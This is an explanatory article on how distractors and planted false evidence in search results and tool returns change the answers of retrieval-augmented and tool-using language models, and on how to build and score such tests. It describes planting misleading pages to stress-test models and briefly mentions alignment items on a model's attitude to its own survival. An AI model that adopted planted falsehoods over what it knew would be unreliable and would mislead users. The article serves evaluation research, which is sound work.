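# How irrelevant and misleading evidence affects language models that search and use tools

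## Search tools, trajectories and two kinds of bad evidence

A large language model can answer many questions from its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights during training. This knowledge can lack rare facts and recent events, and it can contain errors from the training text. Developers therefore connect models to search engines and other tools, so the answers depend partly on pages that nobody checked, some of which are irrelevant or false. A model's sensitivity to bad evidence is the degree to which such pages change its answer.

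### One search or many

The simpler arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that dates from 2020. A program sends the user's question to a search engine and pastes the top few passages into the prompt next to the question. Retrieval happens once, before the model starts writing its answer.

A search on the whole question can miss some of the evidence needed to answer it. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" Answering it takes two hops, from the perfume to the singer and from the singer to her birthplace. A search on the whole question will probably find the page about the perfume, which names Britney Spears, but it may not find a page on where she was born. If it doesn't, the model must supply her birthplace from parametric knowledge, which may work for a singer this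 famous but is risky. A comparison model that Jin and colleagues trained to reason without search took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered Houston.

The alternative is to give the model the search engine as a tool. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that most such systems still follow. The model writes some reasoning, then a query in an agreed format. The surrounding program stops the model, runs the query and appends the result, called the tool return, to the text so far. The model reads the return, reasons again, and either searches again or answers. In *Search-R1* the loop also ended after four actions, whether or not the model had an answer. The full record of a run, including the reasoning, queries, returns and final answer, is called a trajectory.

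On the perfume question, the *Search-R1* model first searched for "Curious fragrance information" and retrieved an encyclopedia passage saying that Spears made the perfume with the cosmetics firm Elizabeth Arden, that it went on sale in 2004, and that its scent includes Louisiana magnolia. Its second search, for "Britney Spears birthplace", returned the answer, McComb, Mississippi. The model still ran a third search, on where McComb is, before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues describe this last search as self-verification, but the model's written reasoning looks more like confusion, since it had just stated that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and then set out to find which city and state that was.

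### Distractors and misleading evidence

Everything the tools returned in that run was accurate, but most of it was irrelevant. A distractor is retrieved text that neither helps answer the question nor asserts a false answer to it. For example, the first search could easily have returned a passage on how perfumers extract magnolia oil. Misleading evidence is retrieved text that states or supports a wrong answer. An example would be a fan page, returned by the second search, that said "Britney Spears was born in New Orleans, Louisiana." The page would be on topic and would answer the question, but incorrectly.

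Irrelevant and misleading evidence are harder to separate in practice. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Without retrieval, it correctly answered Steve Burton. With a retrieved passage about an actor named Jason Gerhardt, known for the role of Cooper Barrett, it answered incorrectly. The passage contains nothing false and isn't about the role of Jason, so it counts as a distractor, but it also gives the model a plausible wrong name.

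*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides added text more finely, into five classes, and illustrates them on the prompt "The capital of Germany is". It measures how much each addition changes the model's raw score for "Berlin", before conversion to a probability. A true statement of the answer raised the score by 4.8, and the false claim that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6. An irrelevant sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false claim. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows the form of the expected answer. The fifth class, a random word, had little effect. One prompt is not enough to rank the classes, but it shows that irrelevant text can affect a model's scores.

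A model should ignore distractors. Yoran and colleagues define a retrieval-robust model as one that should perform better with relevant context and no worse with irrelevant context. Distractors are therefore simple to score, because a model that answers correctly without the passage and wrongly with it has made a mistake.

No such rule works for misleading evidence, because a model in the middle of a run isn't told which page is false. An accurate page on Spears and McComb contradicts the model that believed in Beyoncé and Houston, and the purpose of searching is to let such a page change the model's answer. A model that always sided with its parametric knowledge would be immune to planted falsehoods, but search could never correct its mistakes. The sensible course is therefore to weigh the claim against other pages, parametric knowledge, and any signs of how reliable the page is. Even a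 careful reader would sometimes be fooled. If the New Orleans page is the only one available and the model has no firm belief of its own, adopting the claim is a reasonable inference, even though the claim is false.

### The first measurements

Work on distractors in this sense grew quickly in 2023, starting with arithmetic problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 grade-school word problems and made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father two decades earlier. With a prompt that elicited step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved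 every variant for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was off topic (80.7%).

The drop probably overstates the effect of irrelevant text a little. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which raised the starting score, and any change of wording might have caused some of the loss. Simple measures also recovered part of the loss. An instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the score to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the basic effect with a benchmark that controlled the inserted material more tightly. The irrelevant text disturbed both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

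Yoran and colleagues tested how retrieved passages affect Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on questions from five benchmarks, four of them multi-hop. When they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, the prompted model lost more than 10 points on average. On two of the five benchmarks, the model did worse with the top Google result than with no retrieval. In the single-hop cases they examined, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time with low-ranked search results and 37% of the time with random passages. In the rest, the irrelevant text somehow led the model to a wrong answer that the text did not contain.

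They then tried two remedies. The first was a filter, a small separate model that checked whether the passage supported the answer. If it did not, the language model answered from its parametric knowledge instead. The filter stopped the losses but also discarded many helpful passages. The second remedy was further training on about 1,000 questions, each paired with the best search result, a low-ranked one or a random one, with equal probability. Given random passages, the retrained model did about as well as a model trained on the same task and tested without passages. Because both models were trained on the task, this comparison separates learning to ignore bad passages from getting better at the questions.

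Newer models still have this problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven benchmarks and tested seven reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They screened the distractors to make sure that the added text gave no help with the task. Average scores fell by between 7.6% and 80.6%, depending on the model and the type of distractor. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. For the model with the 80.6% fall, the ordinary mean of the same eleven scores drops by about 45%, which is still a large loss.

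### How models learn to use a search tool

A capable model can follow the loop from instructions and a few examples in its prompt. Developers get better results from tool-use training, which is further training on trajectories that contain tool calls. They do this in two main ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. A stronger model runs the loop on many questions, the developers keep the trajectories that end in a correct answer, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Yao and colleagues did this early on with 3,000 correct trajectories, and their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they had tried on a 62-billion-parameter one. More recently, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini attempt 15,000 questions and kept the 6,300 trajectories with the right format and the right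 answer (*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, 2026). This kind of filter removes runs in which a bad page led to a wrong answer, so the smaller model sees few examples of that failure and no correction of it.

Outcome-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, does not use a teacher. The model makes its own attempts, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes whatever the model did in successful attempts more probable. The standard example is *Search-R1*, in which Jin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that returned three passages per query. The training questions came from two public collections, and the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. A penalty kept the model from drifting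 too far from its starting point. *ReSearch* (2025) appeared in the same month and used much the same method, also without any model reasoning to imitate.

How does a single number at the end teach anything about the steps before it? In the variant now most common, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts each question several times and the training compares the attempts with each other. If r is the reward of one attempt, μ the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation, the attempt gets the weight

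A = (r − μ) / σ

If one attempt in four succeeds, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so every token the model wrote in the successful attempt gets a weight of about +1.7, and every token it wrote in the failures gets about −0.6. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Jin and colleagues also tested GRPO, but their main results come from PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that uses a second trained model to estimate how well an attempt will go.

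A trajectory contains words from both the model and the search engine, and ordinary training would use both. Jin and colleagues masked the search engine's words, so the model learned from its own reasoning and queries and was not trained to produce the retrieved passages. Without the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score over seven question sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

The same model scored 0.304 with plain RAG, using the same search engine and the same number of passages. Part of that gap comes from training on such questions, which the RAG version didn't have, because exact-match scoring rewards practice in giving short answers in the expected form. Training without any search raised the average from 0.181 to 0.276. The reward doesn't depend on how the model handled bad evidence. A run that accepts a false page still earns 1 if it later recovers by luck, and a run that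 weighs two conflicting pages sensibly earns 0 if it picks the wrong one. Whether such training makes a model more or less sensitive to bad pages therefore has to be measured.

### What a searching agent adds

In RAG, the experimenter or the search engine chooses what the model reads. A model in a tool loop writes the queries and decides when to stop, so it partly determines its own evidence. Bad evidence can therefore cause errors in later searches. If the perfume question leads a model to guess Beyoncé in its first reasoning step, its next query will be about Beyoncé's birthplace, and even an accurate page will support the wrong answer, Houston. The stopping point also matters, because a model that answers after one page on Spears relies entirely on that page, whereas one more search might find a second page that contradicts it.

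Unhelpful search results can also stall a run. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed trajectories by hand and attributed 23% of them to empty or uninformative search results, after which the model struggled to find another approach. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and queries. Lee and colleagues found that a tool loop raised their models' scores on clean tasks, but when distractors were present, the models scored lower with tools than without them. They attribute the drop to excessive trust in tool outputs and to early wrong guesses that affect later steps. The distractors in their tests were supplied with the problem, so the result shows how a loop carries bad text forward but doesn't measure how often a model's own searches would return such text.

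Evaluations have to measure that second quantity separately, along with its counterpart, evidence reach, which is the share of runs in which the model retrieves the passage that settles the question. Both vary from run to run in live search, where the model picks its queries and a real search engine returns results from a changing web. Two models may process what they retrieve equally well and still give different answers about the perfume because one searched for Spears and the other for Beyoncé.

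## Choosing the bad evidence for a test

The result of testing a model's sensitivity to bad pages depends largely on which pages the tester chooses. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9% of its average score when given random documents and 38% when given documents that resembled the question. Such figures are hard to interpret without a description of the documents used.

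### Four kinds of distractor

The easiest distractor to ignore is random text, such as a passage on glaciers next to the question about the perfume Curious and its singer's birthplace. Experimenters draw it from a collection unrelated to the question to test whether clutter alone does harm. Lee and colleagues used 100 documents from a Wikipedia-based collection and, in a separate version of the test, 20 logged conversations between strangers and a chatbot. Most of their distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, so length may have caused some of the harm. When a random conversation came after the question, models tended to answer its last message, so Lee and colleagues put every distractor before the question.

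Text on the same topic as the question is harder to dismiss than unrelated text. Test designers usually have a language model write it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, paired with a passage about the birth of his son Robert. This tests whether a model can tell a passage about the subject from one that answers the question. The model that writes the passage may accidentally include the correct answer or invent a false one, and its prose may differ from that of real web pages.

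A hard negative is a passage that a search engine ranks high although it lacks the answer. For the perfume question, it might be a page about another of Britney Spears's perfumes. To find hard negatives, the experimenter runs the question through a real search engine, deletes every passage that contains the answer and keeps the highest-ranked of those left. These are close to what a RAG system reads when its search misses the answer. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher such a passage ranked, the more it distracted the models. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, made the top passages even more distracting. Better search therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the irrelevant passages it still returns are the most convincing ones.

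Hard negatives go wrong mostly through hidden answers. A search engine looks for the answer, so its top results are exactly where an unlabelled correct passage will turn up. A small collection has the opposite fault, since it may hold only one document on the subject and no convincing wrong ones. Amiraz and colleagues tried to steer around the answer. Their retriever represents questions and passages as vectors and returns the passages nearest to the question, so they subtracted the answer's vector from the question's before searching:

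E(q, a) = E(q) − λE(a)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. The passages this search found were less distracting than those from ordinary search with the answers filtered out.

The hardest kind of bad evidence is a document that an agent opened while looking for the answer. An agent looking for Spears's birthplace might open a page about her childhood in Kentwood, Louisiana. Everything on the page could be true, but the town would still be the wrong answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such pages as training material in *LongTraceRL*. They followed a chain of eight Wikipedia links, had a language model write a question that required every step, and let a search agent attempt it five times. They then took the documents that the agent had opened but not cited in a successful run, and filled the remaining space with search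 results it had not opened.

To compare sources of distractors, Lin and colleagues counted how many documents from each source mentioned at least one entity on the path to the answer. The share was 1.35% for random documents, 15% for the results of a single search on the whole question, 42% for documents that the agent saw listed but did not open, and 63% for those it opened. These shares measure overlap with the path and don't show how harmful the distractors are.

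The method also has two weaknesses for building a test. Lin and colleagues removed the known evidence passages but describe no check that the other documents lacked the answer. Some of those documents may contain it, because an agent that reads the same fact on two pages may cite only one. The researchers also kept only runs that ended correctly. That makes sense for training data, but it excludes the runs in which a page led the agent to a wrong answer, and those pages would be the most useful in a test.

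### Scoring a passage's distracting effect

These categories are coarse, and one hard negative may do far more damage than another. Amiraz and colleagues therefore score each passage separately. They give a model the question q and an irrelevant passage p, and instruct it to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Since p never contains the answer, abstaining is always right. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

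DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The score ranges from 0 to 1. It takes little compute because the experimenter reads the probability from the model without having it generate an answer.

One of their questions asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written by a language model describes a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Llama-3.2-3B gave "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.032 on this passage, so the distracting effect was 0.968. The distracting effect for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.043. A second passage, about other Willie Nelson songs in other films, had distracting effects of 0.023 and 0 on the same two models. When the first passage followed a relevant one in the prompt, the small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the second passage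 replaced the first.

The score also predicts how much a distracting passage lowers accuracy when the relevant passage is present. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama-3.2-3B answered 82.6% correctly with only the relevant passage. Its accuracy was 79.4% with an added passage that scored below 0.2 and 71.5% with one that scored above 0.8. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.1% with the low-scoring passage and to 75.2% with the high-scoring one. Across seven models, passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. An experimenter can therefore choose distractors with one model and use them on another, although two models can differ widely on a single item, as they did on the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage.

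Despite the instruction to abstain, a model that already knows the song is from *Honeysuckle Rose* may answer, which gives the passage a high score even though it did not distract the model. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this affects all passages for a question alike, so the score still ranks them. That holds within one question, but they use the same cutoffs, 0.2 and 0.8, for all questions.

A test built from high-scoring passages also measures something close to a worst case. Kukreja and colleagues normally chose the most damaging irrelevant sentence for each prompt. When they chose sentences at random instead, they found the same pattern inside the models, but the amount of damage depended on the selection rule. A report of such a test should therefore state how the passages were selected.

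The scoring work also mixes distractors with misleading evidence. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write four types of passage. Only the same-topic type, which distracted least, avoids naming a wrong answer. The other three present a wrong answer in a hypothetical setting, deny it, or hedge it. A passage that denies a wrong answer is still a distractor, though barely. A hedged passage, such as one in which the Pyramids "may have been built" by some wrong method, supports a false answer and is therefore misleading evidence. An experimenter who pools distractors with misleading evidence can't tell whether the model failed to ignore useless text or was misled by a false claim.

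### How far reasoning models fall

The benchmark in *Lost in the Noise* covers retrieval questions, reasoning problems, alignment questions (for example, on social bias and a model's attitude to its own survival) and customer-service tasks that use tools. Each item comes in four versions: clean, with random documents, with random conversations, and with hard negatives. The retrieval benchmarks already had hard negatives. For the reasoning and alignment items, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write long documents that sounded relevant but didn't help. A language model then checked that each distractor left the question intact and didn't contain or imply the answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the items, leaving 2,766.

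The table gives the fall in average score relative to the clean version.

| Model | Random documents | Random conversations | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
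| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

Hard negatives did the most harm to every model. This is also true when using arithmetic means instead of harmonic means, although the drops are smaller. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three drops are then about 8%, 16% and 29%.

Results on single benchmarks are less consistent. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions about news articles, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0, but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored lower with random documents (41.0) than with hard negatives (63.3). So a distractor that is hard for one model may be easy for another, even among large models, and a test with one model and one benchmark could easily rank the types of distractor in the wrong order.

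Lee and colleagues also claim that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned. They cite drops on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. But their results table lists those scores under hard negatives. With random documents, Gemini fell from 94.0 to 90.0 and DeepSeek from 93.0 to 87.0. Some other results in the table do support the claim. For example, random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on the survival questions from 84.7 to 49.5.

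The percentages in the table include some effect of length, because the main comparison doesn't match lengths across types and the random conversations were the longest. But content clearly matters too. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues mixed types while holding the total length constant. Mixtures did more harm than any single type, and the mixtures with hard negatives did the most. The team also sorted distractors by similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the reasoning grew longer.

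The published prompts for the checks are also a problem, because they describe a distractor as an "incorrect option", as in a multiple-choice test. One requires the distractor to be the same type of thing as the answer, such as a date for a date, which makes little sense for a long document. Another checks whether the distractor is factually false. Taken literally, this criterion would favor misleading evidence over useless text, and the hard-negative column may contain both.

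### When any retrieved text does harm

Good evidence may not help small models, although distractor tests normally assume that good evidence helps and bad evidence hurts. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a multi-hop question set, with a search engine over 500,000 Wikipedia passages. The main experiment used four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Each answered without retrieval, with ordinary retrieved passages, and with an "oracle" passage that contained the answer, placed at the top. The main results cover only the 756 questions for which the Wikipedia collection had such a passage.

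Pandey first sorted each model's questions into known and unknown, based on whether the model answered them correctly without retrieval. The table gives the share of known questions that each model still answered correctly when it had text to read. It leaves out the smallest model, which had only 11 known questions.

| Model size | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Oracle passage |
|---|---|---|---|
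| 1.5 billion | 100% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even an oracle passage, one that contains the right answer, made the models lose 42% to 57% of their correct answers. The harm from oracle and ordinary retrieval did not differ significantly at 1.5 billion parameters (p = 0.26) or 3 billion (p = 0.07), and Pandey concludes that the presence of text harms these models, whatever its quality. At 7 billion, the oracle passage did less harm than ordinary retrieval (p = 0.003).

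On unknown questions the 7-billion-parameter model gained little, reaching 8.0% with ordinary retrieval and 14.6% with the oracle passage. Known questions made up 18.5% of its total, so the net effect of ordinary retrieval, in percentage points, was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0

The 100% is true by construction, because a question counts as known only if the model answered it correctly without retrieval. Lucky guesses therefore count as known, and the score can only fall from there. "Oracle" means only that the passage contains the answer string, which may be far from enough to answer a multi-hop question. Exact-match scoring also rejects wordy correct answers, and counting those would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. A non-significant difference doesn't prove equal harm. The oracle passage reduced the loss by 7 or 8 points in both of the smaller models, and a larger set of known questions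 might well have shown a significant difference.

The default prompt could also explain the loss, because it told models to answer from the provided context. Pandey tried a prompt that let the 3-billion-parameter model fall back on its own knowledge. On 200 questions the model scored 12.5%, against 12.0% with the default prompt and 19.5% without retrieval, so the wording explains little of the loss. A small model can therefore look very sensitive to distractors when it is bad at reading any added text, and a test needs a condition with good evidence to distinguish the two.

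### What irrelevant text does inside a model

Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no instruction training. In one test, they always gave each model the two paragraphs needed to answer a HotpotQA question, and varied how many paragraphs they added that didn't support the answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% with no extra paragraphs, 70% with two, 44% with four and 18% with eight. Mistral-7B fell from 72% to 24%, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72% to 22%.

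Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few attention heads, the components through which a model draws information from earlier words in its input. What these heads took from the irrelevant text mainly raised the scores of words connected with that text, rather than pushing directly against the right answer. The right answer lost support because the heads drew less from the question. When the researchers blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added context, the models regained 57% of their lost accuracy on average over four tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, blocking the heads raised accuracy from 18% to 47% with eight extra paragraphs but left it at 44% with four.

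The HotpotQA result has the usual confound that each added paragraph also lengthens the prompt. A separate test on simple factual prompts varied the irrelevant text from 1 to 300 tokens, and the loss of support for the right answer levelled off at about 50 tokens. This is evidence against length as the main cause, but only for short prompts about single facts, so it may not apply to eight encyclopedia paragraphs, which are much longer.

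### Checks before using a test set

The first check is that the distractors don't contain the answer. A text search catches exact matches but misses paraphrases, so Amiraz and colleagues add an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. They reject a passage if it contains the answer string or entails the sentence "the answer to {question} is {answer}". Kukreja and colleagues also reject long irrelevant paragraphs that contain the subject of the question, other valid answers to the same kind of question, or words close in meaning to the answer. These extra filters suit random text but would remove most good hard negatives.

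Neither filter catches a correct answer that is missing from the benchmark's list, so a person should read a sample, starting with the distractors that seem to help. For multi-hop questions, the check should cover every step. A page that names Spears as the singer behind Curious doesn't contain "McComb, Mississippi", but it gives half the solution to a model that would otherwise have guessed Beyoncé.

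The simplest way to control for length is to replace one passage with another that has the same number of tokens, counted with the tested model's tokenizer, and to keep the number and order of passages the same. If the test has to add text, it needs a comparison version with the same amount of neutral text. Without these controls, a fall in accuracy could come from a longer prompt, and a difference between two types of distractor could come from one being longer than the other.

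The last check is for style. The experimenter trains a simple text classifier, such as logistic regression on word counts, to tell planted passages from an equal number of ordinary ones, using some questions for training and others for scoring. If accuracy is near 50%, word choice doesn't reveal which passages were planted, but if it is 90%, the tested model may be reacting to style rather than content. Passages written to a recipe are especially easy to detect, because a phrase like "popular misconception" will recur in them far more often than on real pages. One remedy is to have the same model rewrite both the planted and the ordinary passages, then repeat the answer check, since a rewrite can add the answer to a distractor or drop it from the real evidence.

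## Choosing the measure and the baseline

Suppose a tester plants the page that gives Britney Spears's birthplace as New Orleans and asks a model the perfume question. The model might answer New Orleans, guess Houston, decline to answer, or answer McComb despite the page. The first three responses lower accuracy equally, although only New Orleans suggests that the model believed the page. Even that answer may be sensible if the model didn't know where Spears was born. The tester therefore has to record which wrong answer the model gave and what it would have answered without the page.

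### Definitions

The tester runs the same model in the same tool loop under three conditions. Tool returns are accurate in the clean condition, contain the chosen bad evidence in the bad condition, and carry no information about the task in the no-evidence condition. If Acc is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in a condition, then

accuracy drop = Acc(clean) − Acc(bad)

no-evidence baseline = Acc(none)

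The other two measures track one planted answer, b:

adoption rate = (runs with b in a tool return and b as the final answer) / (runs with b in a tool return)

override rate = the same fraction, over only the questions that the model answers correctly without a tool

The accuracy drop and the baseline work for any kind of bad evidence. Adoption and override work only when the evidence contains a specific wrong answer, so they can't be used with an irrelevant passage such as one on extracting magnolia oil.

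### What accuracy leaves out

The accuracy drop is a net figure. With the same questions in both conditions,

accuracy drop = P(right when clean, wrong when bad) − P(wrong when clean, right when bad)

so pages that ruin some answers and happen to help with others can leave accuracy unchanged. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, report a case where accuracy even rose. They planted true pages that answered a slightly different question, such as a page on the film first announced as Best Picture when the question asked for the official winner. On BrowseComp+, a set of hard research questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% after the planting, yet it gave the neighboring question's answer in 5.0% of runs. Some of the improvement may be chance, since clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points over three repeats. But in one run the agent did use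 the planted answer as a clue to the right one.

Accuracy can also fall much further than adoption rises. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered retrieved passages by rule, for example by swapping a place name or inserting "never", and gave them to a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. When all three passages contained an alteration, the model got wrong 72.0% of the questions it had answered correctly from clean passages. Only 15.2% of its responses contained the false value, and 62.9% were refusals. The prompt encouraged refusals by telling the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to say that it lacked information. The percentages are rough because the study has only 37 distinct questions, but they show that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how often a model believes the planted claim.

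Adoption and refusal can overlap. In Fasolino's test, 57.6% of the adopting answers quoted the false value and then reported that the context was insufficient. A program that searches for the false value counts these answers as adoptions, but a reader would probably call them refusals, so the tester needs to decide how to count them before scoring. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which tests how models react when someone suggests a candidate answer, reports adoption among all responses, adoption among responses that commit to an answer, and the change in abstention. With these figures, a reader can tell whether adoption fell because the model resisted the suggestion or because it stopped answering.

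The test also shows why adoption must be measured against a background rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss gave the candidate answer in 6% of responses without the suggestion and in 19% with it, so the suggestion accounts for 13 percentage points. If a planted answer is easy to confuse with the truth, a model will sometimes give it even without the suggestion.

### Why adoption alone does not show a fault

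Models use tools to get information they lack, so adopting a false answer from a tool isn't a fault when the model has no better information. The override rate excludes questions the model can't answer without a tool. If a model answers McComb without a tool but New Orleans after reading the planted page, the page has replaced a correct answer, which is much stronger evidence of a fault.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, applied both measures to 14 models and three tools. The search test used 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The models wrote their own queries to a real search service, and a language model rewrote the results before the tested model read them. Each question had three false answers, which the researchers used in separate runs:

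- A confusable answer was a real value that had once been correct or was close to the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor.
- An unrelated answer was the correct answer to some other question, so a page might name "11" as the chancellor.
- A fictitious answer was an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an absurd number or date.

The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarizes a document on request. The researchers either replaced a main claim in its summary or left the true claims in place and added a false one. In one replacement, the summary of the paper introducing the Transformer described a network built on convolution instead of attention. The third tool was a code executor for arithmetic. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor that was fixed for each problem, and reversed the sign in half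 of the problems.

A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the average over the 14 models.

| Tool | False content | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Confusable answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | Unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Search | Fictitious answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | True claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
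| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The models were good at rejecting a number when the question asked for a person. They did worse with fictitious names, which are usually the right type of answer and hard for a model to distinguish from the names of real newcomers. When the false answer was easily confused with the true one, the models abandoned more than half of their correct answers. All 14 models correctly answered without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that had flown to space earlier but hadn't reached orbit.

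Two models with similar knowledge can have very different override rates. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 67.8% and 67.0% of the search questions correctly without a tool, but their override rates were 66.0% and 30.0%. The same model's override rate can also vary widely between tools. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, had an override rate of 59.1% in search and 4.7% with the code executor.

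The benefit of the override rate is clearest when questions are grouped by volatility. Models adopted the confusable answer on 59.7% of questions whose answers never change, 66.1% of slow-changing ones and 76.6% of fast-changing ones. The override rate barely changed, at 53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%. The rise in adoption therefore seems to come mostly from questions that the models couldn't answer anyway. Some of it may not come from the search results, because many of the confusable answers were correct a few years ago. A model with outdated parametric knowledge would name Olaf Scholz without reading anything. The override rate excludes those runs too, because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly.

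The search test was also harsh. The rewriting removed the correct answer from every set of results and kept the websites' domain names, so a reputable site could appear to state the falsehood. A model that searched again found only more pages that supported the false answer or didn't address the question. The 56.4% therefore applies to a model whose search results support the false answer and never give the correct one, not to a model that finds one bad page among several good ones.

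### Which runs belong in the denominator

The adoption rate is calculated only over runs in which the false answer reached the model. This is the right denominator for measuring how a model treats what it reads, but a model that chooses when to search partly determines which questions are counted. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to compare search results with what it already knew, its adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%. But the new instruction also changed how often the model searched. On the 316 questions where the false answer came up under both prompts, adoption fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. On another 85 questions, the false answer came up only under the new prompt, and the model adopted it on 13 of them. Presumably, the model would otherwise have answered many of these 85 from parametric knowledge without searching. Adding these easier questions to the denominator produced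 most of the apparent improvement.

The same effect can change a ranking. Yang and colleagues tested four frontier models on 90 of the search questions, with confusable false answers. The false answer appeared in 54 to 90 runs, depending on the model. We calculated the last column of the table ourselves by dividing the number of adoptions by all 90 questions.

| Model | Runs with the false answer in a return | Adoption | Override | False answers over all 90 questions |
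|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 52.0% | 36.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 59.3% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 49.2% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 48.9% | 34.9% | 48.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate but tied for the fewest false answers overall, because the planted answer reached it least often. Grok 4.6 had the lowest adoption rate and the most false answers. A developer choosing a model to deploy would care more about false answers overall (the last column), while a researcher studying how models weigh evidence would care more about adoption. The override rates, between 33.3% and 40.0%, are too imprecise to rank the models. Sonnet's 95% interval runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, and each model had only one attempt to show what it knew without a tool.

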